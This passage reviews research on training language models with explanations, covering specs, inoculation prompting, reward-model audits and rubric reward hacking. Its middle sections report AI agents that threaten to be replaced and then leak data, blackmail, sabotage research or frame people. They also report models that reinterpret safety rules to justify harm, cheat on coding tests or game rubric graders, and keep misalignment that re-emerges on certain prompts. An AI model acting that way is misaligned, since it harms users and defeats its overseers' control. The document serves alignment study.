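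The models that had changed their behaviour could still explain the charter, and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Some models trained by reinforcement learning quoted the charter in their reasoning but then picked the cheapest crew. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar gap in Gemini 3 Flash, where early versions could list the values in their training documents but didn't reliably act on them in conversation. So a developer can't ask a model about a reason to check whether it has affected the model's behaviour.

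Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but never determined a training decision. When all the training decisions followed the charter, the largest model applied these clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had read unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed clerks applying the two clauses with general descriptions of the same length. Part of the apparent learning from explanations therefore came from worked examples in the documents.

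### Agents under threat of replacement

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on a more realistic safety problem. The model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, and explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means.

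The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user, with no tools or emails. The rival method, based on deliberative alignment, used examples that included written reasoning about the spec but left out the documents.

| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
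| Documents, then examples with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar figures, including 3% and 11% for the last row. The effect on these models is therefore much better established than the one with cheese. But the rival method also gave reasons, inside its example answers, so the table compares two ways of giving reasons rather than reasons with verdicts.

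The documents may not have taught the models anything that more examples couldn't have. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a given level of performance. Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer if the examples included reasoning and 60 times fewer if they didn't. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, and harmful actions were close to zero either way. On this test, then, the documents mostly reduced the number of examples Qwen3 needed. A harder test might still show a difference, since both versions of the model almost never failed this one.

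The documents also gave some protection against bad examples. In Baines and colleagues' version, replacing 2% of the examples with ones that violated the spec raised Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the rate was 65%. With 20% bad examples, the rate for the model with the documents returned to 67%, about where it had started.

### Reasons or just more detail

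A spec that explains its rules is also longer and more specific than one that doesn't, so any benefit could come from the extra detail. To test this, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third split them into many sub-rules until it was as long as the version with reasons. They gave models the same amount of training on each.

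Both longer specs reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. Sub-rules therefore helped too, and some of the benefit of explaining a rule may come from making it more precise. Reasons did have an advantage against one particular fault, which the researchers call policy misuse. This is when a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act, for example by treating a rule about protecting the company's interests as permission to leak data. (The example is invented.)

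| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

It makes sense that reasons would help most here. A model can find a loophole in a rule's wording, but it is harder to do that while keeping to the rule's purpose. The difference on Qwen3 is too small to be strong evidence, so support for this comes mainly from one model.

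### Showing the reasoning behind a good action

Reasons can also go into the example answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research and framing people for crimes in invented scenarios where it had a goal and an opportunity to pursue it unethically. On average, the model took the opportunity 22% of the time.

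The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios, kept only answers in which the model behaved well, and trained on about 10,000 of these. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, even though the scenarios closely resembled the tests. They then generated new answers using a prompt that also instructed the model to think carefully about its role, be open about uncertainty, avoid deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed this instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets of answers, but in the new ones it also discussed its values and obligations. Training on the best version of the new set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

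This is good evidence that demonstrating the right action teaches less than demonstrating it with a reason. A score for the action alone would have been the same in both cases, since every answer avoided the unethical option. But the extra instruction probably changed other things about the answers, such as their tone and how readily the model deferred to people.

Training on scenarios so close to the test could also have fixed the behavior it measured without changing much else. So the researchers built a different dataset, called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma, not the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks Claude what to do. Claude gives a considered answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's model spec.

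To make the dataset, Claude took a section of the constitution, invented a relevant scenario, and wrote and then improved the user's message. It then drafted an answer and rewrote it with that section in view. The final rewrite mattered most. Without it, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, compared with about 1% for the full procedure. When Claude didn't improve the user's message, the rate was 2%, a difference that could be chance.

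Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model gave difficult advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test, and it gave better results on a broader automated assessment of the model's conduct. The model only gave advice in these conversations, yet training on them changed how it acted as an agent. This is some of the best evidence that reasons affect generalization, because if they only made learning faster, they should have helped most on situations like those in training. The evidence is not conclusive, because the rewriting step could have improved the advice itself as well as the explanation. Training on the same advice with the explanations removed would separate the two effects.

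The finished models fit the same pattern, although they differ in many other ways. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and it almost stopped blackmailing people. But in situations very different from those it was trained on, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

### How well the effect lasts

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, some of which included the characters' reasons for their actions. Training on a large, well-constructed set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmful requests.

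OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose a good action in a difficult situation, including why each AI had avoided the alternative. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that chose the bad action, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions close to their subject. On tests of agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. In one test of concern for people's well-being, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour.

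These results may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI left out safety training to avoid hiding the documents' effect, so the model never saw examples of good conduct that the documents could have explained. In Li and colleagues' experiments, documents also had far less effect without such examples. OpenAI's result is strong evidence that reading about good behaviour isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether a reason changes what a model learns from an example or a correction.

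Google DeepMind did include examples. Fine-tuning Gemini on conversations that demonstrated the desired traits improved its results on all four safety tests, while midtraining improved most of them. Midtraining had given no benefit for many weeks. The team believes that explaining how to trade one value off against another helped, but it has not tested this. Gemini also over-generalized from conversations in which it asked for clarification of unclear requests, and began asking all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Although each conversation was reasonable by itself, the set as a whole fitted the rule "always ask".

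Only a comparison of training with and without reasons can show how much the reasons add, because broad generalization can have other causes. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved conduct well outside the areas used in training, and that the improvement held up when people or programs put pressure on the model.

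### Attaching a reason to a preference

The experiment closest to feedback on an output comes from robotics. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used a method called ReCouPLe to train reward models on pairs of simulated robot movements. Each pair came with a label for the better movement and a short reason for the choice.

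Each scene contains a large cube and a small one, and the robot should handle the large one. In the training data for picking up a cube, the large cube is always red and the small one blue. A reward model that prefers red cubes therefore fits the labels just as well as one that prefers large cubes. The researchers swapped the colours to see which rule the reward model had learned.

ReCouPLe turns each movement τ into a list of numbers φ(τ), and uses an existing language model to turn the task description and the reason ("the cube is larger") into lists θ and ψ of the same length. The reward is φ(τ) · θ, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The method then splits φ(τ) into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a part at right angles to it:

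φ∥(τ) = (φ(τ) · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ and φ⊥(τ) = φ(τ) − φ∥(τ)

ReCouPLe splits the reward into r∥, which the stated reason accounts for, and r⊥, which it doesn't. In the stricter of two versions, training predicts the preference from r∥ alone and penalizes any difference in r⊥ by (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))². Suppose the preferred movement, A, has r∥ = 3 and r⊥ = 1, and the other, B, has r∥ = 1 and r⊥ = −1. Ordinary preference training uses the total reward difference of 4. ReCouPLe uses only the difference of 2 in r∥, and the penalty of 4 pushes the two values of r⊥ together. A further term keeps r∥ from accounting for the whole reward.

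The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right movement after the colours were swapped. The researchers trained each model on two tasks and described the scene to it either in numbers or in images.

| Reward model | Pick up (numbers) | Place (numbers) | Pick up (images) | Push (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 60.0% | 82.0% | 16.7% | 67.3% |
| Reasons as an extra prediction task | 62.0% | 80.0% | 29.0% | 81.3% |
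| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82.0% | 94.0% | 70.7% | 98.7% |

A score of 16.7% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so that reward model had mostly learned to judge by colour. With the original colours, it was right 87% of the time. In the middle row, the reward model only had to predict the same reasons as an additional output, and this helped little on the numerical tasks. How a developer uses a reason can therefore matter as much as having one.

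Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of preference pairs from 200 to 2,000 per task. The extra pairs hardly helped without reasons, but with ReCouPLe, accuracy on picking up a cube rose from 82.0% with 1,000 pairs to 91.3% with 2,000. Reasons therefore do more than save time, at least when the data can't distinguish between two rules. They were also useful when only a quarter of the pairs had them, with accuracy still at 78.3%.

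But the reason may not have singled out size by itself. The part of the system that processes movements has not learned what "larger" means when training starts, so with one task it could learn to associate the reason with redness. In the other task of each pair, the large cube was always blue. Giving the same reason for both tasks trains the system to use one feature that explains both sets of preferences, and only size does. Varied data therefore contributed to the result, and it also helped without reasons. Training on images from four tasks instead of two raised the preference-only model's accuracy at picking up a cube from 16.7% to 53.3%, while ReCouPLe reached 96.0%.

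The robots were simulated, and a program generated the reasons, which were always correct in the cube experiments. In a harder version where the background colour was misleading and the reasons varied, the less strict version of ReCouPLe scored 79.3% and 90.0% on two tasks, compared with 36.7% and 22.7% when training used only preferences. It is unclear whether the method would work for language models, whose faults are harder to describe in a few words than the size of a cube.

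### Giving bad behaviour an excuse

A different line of research leaves the bad example in the training data and changes the apparent reason for it. Suppose a dataset teaches a model to solve mathematics problems, but the user's guess is right in every problem, so the answers fit both "solve the problem" and "agree with the user". For cases like this, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added a request for the unwanted behaviour to every training prompt. To keep a model from learning to cheat on coding tests, for example, they trained it on cheating solutions with an instruction to write code that only passes the tests. They then tested the model without the instruction. In all four settings, the model learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the skill.

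Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, give a simpler example. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered ordinary requests in English but often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization. The training answers were the same in both cases, and only the explanation for them changed.

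Both groups think this works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time by default and 90% of the time when told to. In the simplest case, the push towards Spanish from each example is one minus the probability of Spanish, so the instruction cuts it from 0.99 to 0.10. Because the model already does what the example shows, training puts little pressure on its general habits. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to protect better against it, although the relationship was noisy.

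The method can also limit emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) cite a 75% to 90% reduction when Anthropic used inoculation in realistic reinforcement learning where a model had learned to cheat.

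### The mismatch between training and test prompts

Some of these results may have a less interesting explanation. Inoculation adds a fixed sentence to every training prompt and leaves it out of the test prompts. A model could learn to behave in the new way only when that sentence is present, and any sentence would have this effect, regardless of its meaning. The model would then look better because the test prompts differ from the training prompts, and it might lose wanted behaviour along with unwanted behaviour.

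Tan and colleagues' controls suggest that this explanation is incomplete. They wrote a placebo that closely resembled a working instruction about insecure code but didn't mention errors. Neither the placebo nor a meaningless string of characters gave any protection. They also taught a model that a character called Alice answers in capitals. "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation against capitals, which it had not done before. The wording was the same both times, so the meaning must have mattered.

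But the mismatch probably explains part of the effect, and how much seems to depend on the task. In some later experiments, irrelevant sentences also suppressed what the model had learned, and inoculation suppressed the wanted behaviour as well as the unwanted. Wording the instruction differently in each training prompt can reduce the mismatch. This usually restored much of the wanted behaviour, but in most cases it also restored some of the unwanted behaviour.

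A model can also keep the unwanted behaviour and show it only under certain conditions. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on harmful advice, with a "malicious, evil assistant" instruction in the prompts. After training, the models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without that instruction and 48.1% of the time with it.

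Harmless prompts can have a similar effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that instructions resembling the training prompt in form could bring back misaligned behaviour even if they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but remained when the model trained on its own outputs or when the examples included reasoning, and reinforcement learning at large developers usually has both features. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version that uses an invented marker instead of an ordinary instruction and has the same weakness.

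The prompts that bring back the misaligned behaviour are mostly ones that the model represents internally in a similar way to the training prompt. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal state after each test prompt with its average state during training. In the smaller of two models, the similarity between these states had a correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the meaning of the text. A prompt's wording therefore doesn't fully predict whether it will bring back the behaviour, and a developer who only reads the prompts may not recognise the ones that do.

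Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a small add-on to the model that they first train to produce the unwanted behaviour. They attach it while the model learns the task, then remove it. Because the adapter already accounts for the unwanted behaviour in the examples, training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn it. In its basic form, this method strongly suppressed the unwanted behaviour and left far fewer prompts that could bring it back, but the models also kept less of the wanted behaviour than with inoculation prompts. The method works without any instruction, which supports the idea that accounting for a behaviour during training changes what carries over. As with inoculation prompts, the developer must know in advance which behaviour to account for.

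## Whether the stated reasons are accurate

A program wrote the reasons in Hwang and colleagues' cube experiments, so they were always correct, but people and AI judges make mistakes. Suppose a rater rejects the friendly Eiffel Tower answer because the tone is irritating, then looks for a reason to give, spots the date and writes "wrong year". The year is wrong, so a model trained on that reason will still learn something useful about dates, but the reason would mislead a developer who wanted to know what raters dislike. A reason can also be false, as when a rater marks a correct answer as inaccurate because it sounds unsure.

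### One impression colours every score

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression affects scores that should be separate. If the effect is strong, scores for accuracy, tone and relevance partly measure that same impression.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to mark ten kinds of error in answers from several language models. As an attention check, they paired some requests with answers to different requests. This made the answers irrelevant but no less factually accurate, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers than in correctly paired ones.

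Confidence had a similar effect. The researchers instructed models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and carefully labelled a sample themselves for comparison. The workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but the workers marked more errors in the cautious answers. A factual-accuracy scorer trained on these labels would partly learn to reward confidence.

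AI judges show a halo too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured it as the correlation between a judge's errors on different criteria, so 0 means the errors are unrelated. The median AI judge had a halo of 0.19 on one set of student essays and 0.37 on another. The two trained human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for the judges and the people, found a larger halo in the AI judges than in the people, so Sunkavalli considers it unsettled which group has the larger halo.

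Asking about each criterion in a separate query roughly halved the median halo across six cheaper models, from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate queries by default for this reason. Separate queries multiply the cost, though, and some training methods don't use them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, scores every criterion in the rubric with a single query.

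Judges also differ in how harshly they score. On a 1,000-point scale, Sunkavalli's 12 judges ranged from 30 points more lenient than the human scores to 189 points harsher, although all 12 correlated about equally well with those scores. GRPO would cancel a constant offset because it subtracts the group's average. Harshness matters more when a developer uses a pass mark or changes judges. Replacing one version of Claude Sonnet with the next lowered the same essays' scores by 133 points, which a developer could mistake for a decline in quality.

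### Faults that raters don't notice

A rater can't give "wrong year" as a reason without noticing the year. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the usual model of how people choose between two answers:

log-odds of choosing the first answer = η + β · Δ

Here Δ is how much better the first answer is by the standards the rater would apply after careful thought, β is how strongly that difference affects the choice, and η is a bias, such as a habit of picking whichever answer comes first. Without bias, a large difference that raters barely notice (Δ = 2, β = 0.1) and a small one that they see clearly (Δ = 0.2, β = 1) both give log-odds of 0.2, so raters choose the better answer 55% of the time. A standard reward model gives the two answers in each pair nearly equal scores. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate Δ, β and η, however many a developer collects.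 Even if β is known and there is no bias, the number of choices needed to find out which answer is better grows as 1/β² when β is small.

Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to see. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, so the majority is correct in every comparison. But if a developer collects the three comparisons equally often and fits the Bradley-Terry formula to them, B scores highest because raters choose it over C so often. The scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

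These choices don't fit any set of scores. If they did, the log-odds would add up to zero around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, but they add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Xing looked for such loops in 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score per chatbot determined the votes. Fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%. This is good evidence that one score per chatbot doesn't fully explain the votes, but weak evidence about attention, because different users asked different questions, which could also produce loops. The result also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

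One remedy is to tell raters what to look at. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tried this with simulated robot arms. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The method identifies such neglected features from the demonstrations and shows the teacher two movements that differ in one of them. It also asks the teacher to focus on that feature, and then interprets the answer as a judgement of that feature alone:

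probability of choosing movement 1 = σ(β · w · (φ₁ − φ₂))

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the two movements' values for the neglected feature and w is the weight the robot is trying to learn. The other features drop out, so the answer comes with its reason attached.

In simulations, choosing the questions this way improved the learned reward by an average of 13.0% over the standard method after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, choosing better questions and naming the feature each helped, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer.

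But the researchers gave the participants the robot's objectives and gave the software the correct neglected feature, so the study didn't test what happens when the diagnosis is wrong. Questions about one feature also don't show how to weigh it against the others, which is why the learned reward got worse after the first few questions in some simulations. The equivalent for a chatbot would be "Check the date in each answer, then choose", which helps only if the developer already suspects the dates.

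### Whether a labelled score measures its label

ArmoRM, an open reward model, gives each answer 19 scores with labels such as helpfulness and truthfulness, then combines them using weights that depend on the question. An informal audit in 2026 tested how often each score, used alone, picked the answer people had preferred. Only one of the 19 passed on 800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, while 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on pairs from HelpSteer2.

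HelpSteer2's ratings cover five of the labelled qualities, which made it possible to build pairs of answers that differed by at least two points on one quality and at most one point on the others.

| Score | Anthropic's data | HelpSteer2, overall | HelpSteer2, pairs that differ mainly in this quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
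| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The scores may have failed on Anthropic's data because the labels are wrong. Raters had to choose the more helpful answer for part of that data and the less harmful one for the rest, yet the helpfulness score did worse than guessing and the safety score was right only 52% of the time. Many of the scores are also correlated (0.94 for helpfulness and correctness, 0.86 for safety and honesty), so the 19 labels cover far fewer than 19 separate qualities.

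The other explanation is that Anthropic's data doesn't test the labels. A score could measure verbosity perfectly and still favor the rejected answer most of the time if raters preferred shorter answers. When someone asks for help with a crime, raters should usually reject the more helpful answer. The data is also noisy. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found that a reward model trained on this dataset still preferred the rejected answer in 26% of pairs. They trace many of these disagreements to ambiguous examples.

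The last column of the table suggests that each explanation is right about some of the scores. The verbosity score clearly measures verbosity, and the complexity score probably measures complexity, though the evidence is only 35 pairs. The helpfulness and correctness scores were right only about two-thirds of the time, even on pairs chosen to isolate those qualities, so they are less reliable than their names imply. A developer who relied on the correctness score to catch false dates would miss many of them.

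The audit's totals exaggerate the contrast between datasets. Its pass mark on Anthropic's data was 65%, so the truthfulness score failed at 60%, even though that is well above chance for 800 pairs. Four of the scores in the table were below 65% on HelpSteer2 overall but still counted as passes there.

### Explanations written after the verdict

Critiques have the same problem, because a person or model can choose first and invent a reason afterwards. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024), Just, Jin and colleagues showed that invented reasons can still be useful. They told a language model which of two answers had won and asked it to explain why. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, adding a term that rewarded it for predicting the explanation. On one dataset, this model needed about 3,000 pairs to match ordinary DPO trained on 9,000.

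However, the explanations had to fit the answers. A model trained on explanations shuffled between pairs won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the originals, and one trained on explanations with their meaning reversed won 10%. Shuffling may have done more damage because it trained the model to write text unrelated to the question, whereas reversed explanations stayed on the subject. The model learned faster from general explanations, such as "clearer and more concise", than from detailed ones, probably because the same few qualities recur across many pairs.

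An explanation that describes the answers correctly can therefore help training, even though nobody knows whether it was the original reason for the choice. The original reason matters more when a developer uses the explanation to check the judge. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested AI judges on the same two summaries, one from a language model and one from an older program, and changed only irrelevant information about them. The judges saw the summaries with no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, or an impressive but meaningless badge.

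Labels and badges substantially changed the judges' choices and explanations, whereas a judge that explains its real reasons should give much the same explanation each time. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a similar pattern in literary criticism, where AI evaluators praised a feature of a text under one author label and criticised it under another.

Tapwal and colleagues reduced the problem by making the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, before choosing a summary. The judge then had to score the summaries from those notes, which it could not change. This prevents it from rewriting the evidence to suit a verdict, but a judge that already favours one summary could still select quotations that support that summary.

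An explanation can also be true but incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations of why a system had denied a request, in cases where it did so for several reasons. If an explanation correctly names only one of two reasons, someone who fixes that problem will be turned down again. A critique has the same defect if it mentions only the wrong date in an answer that is also insulting.

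Three AI judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly for correctness, but these ratings were little better than guessing at identifying which explanations would lead to an approved request. Given one explanation that would and one that wouldn't, the judges rated the first higher only 56% to 62% of the time, counting ties as half. When the researchers instead asked one of the judges whether changing exactly the facts the explanation named would get the request approved, that figure was 96% or 97%.

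### Faults that overlap or aren't on the list

Even a careful rater may not be able to assign a fault to one label. A defamatory claim about a real person, for example, is both false and harmful. If the rater ticks only "false", the harm scorer's training data marks the claim as harmless. If the rater ticks both, the claim loses points twice, which the developer may not want. The claim is also harmful largely because it is false. The same accusation, if true, could belong in a good newspaper article, so a harm scorer that can't check facts may learn to penalise accusations in general.

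Raters can also disagree about whether a fault is present. Agreement among Hosking and colleagues' workers was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Looking up the facts can settle most disputes about errors. But a dispute about whether a joke is offensive may have no answer that everyone accepts, and a single "offensive" label hides that disagreement just as a verdict would.

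A list can also leave out what matters most. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three levels of quality by telling it how deep, precise and nuanced to be. Fifty-one lawyers then either scored the results against rubrics written by legal experts or chose the better of two. Their choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for their rubric scores, and took less than half as long. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, the better and worse documents got the same score, so the rubrics mostly didn't cover what made the documents different.

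The result is weaker evidence against rubrics than it seems, because the better documents were also longer. Yang and colleagues estimate that length was associated with about two-thirds of the advantage the lawyers' choices had over guessing. The lawyers may have used length as a shortcut, or the better work may have needed more space.

### Learning to satisfy the rubric

Errors in a rubric become more serious once a policy trains against it, because training reinforces whatever earns points. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong AI grader. At regular intervals, they had three more capable models check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied. The table shows the share of these criteria, weighted by importance,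 that all three models rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak grader, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with this grader improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain. The grader made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted something on roughly the right subject.

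A better grader fixed most of this but not the gaps in the rubrics. Judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model to the original, while judges that gave an overall opinion without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The model improved mainly on criteria that reward an answer for including something, which may have encouraged it to write longer answers with more claims, some of them false. AI judges often favour longer answers, which makes the preference for the original model more striking. But all the judges were AIs, and the link between the rubrics' design and the worse answers is only a correlation.

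Adding up the criteria can also let an answer make up for failing an important one by meeting easy ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. Suppose a rubric for the Eiffel Tower question gives 3 points for the right year and 1 each for four easy items, such as politeness and mentioning Paris. An answer with the wrong year and all four easy items scores 4/7, or 0.57, while one with only the right year scores 0.43. To prevent this, the paper groups criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only by meeting all of them. If the year and two easy items form a group worth 5 points, the answer with the wrong year drops to 2/7, or 0.29. But the answer with only the right year drops to 0, so a developer has to choose the groups carefully.

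Other repairs change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out random criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one criterion but can't add missing ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, which should help with faults that appear only after the policy starts exploiting the rubric.

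### Why narrow questions are easier to correct

Defenders of separate feedback can reply that researchers found many of these errors because the judgements were narrow enough to check. Anyone can look up the year if a rater marks an answer "wrong year", but if the rater only prefers another answer, a second person's disagreement doesn't show who was mistaken or about what. Hosking and colleagues could measure how confidence affected factual judgements because they had raters' factual judgements to compare with their own.

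Narrow judgements also make it clearer what to fix. When a grader accepts answers that meet half of a two-part criterion, a developer can split the criterion in two. Mu and colleagues showed that a few hundred labelled answers can be enough to improve a grader's instructions. The judges in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* were poor at rating whether an explanation was correct, but at least one was excellent when asked about a definite consequence. Wording the question well mattered more there than how broad or narrow the feedback was in principle.

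Checking each label can't reveal a fault that has no label, though. Mahmoud and colleagues found the gaps in their rubrics by asking for overall verdicts, which contradicted the rubric scores. So a developer who collects reasons still needs some overall verdicts from people or models that haven't seen the list of labels.
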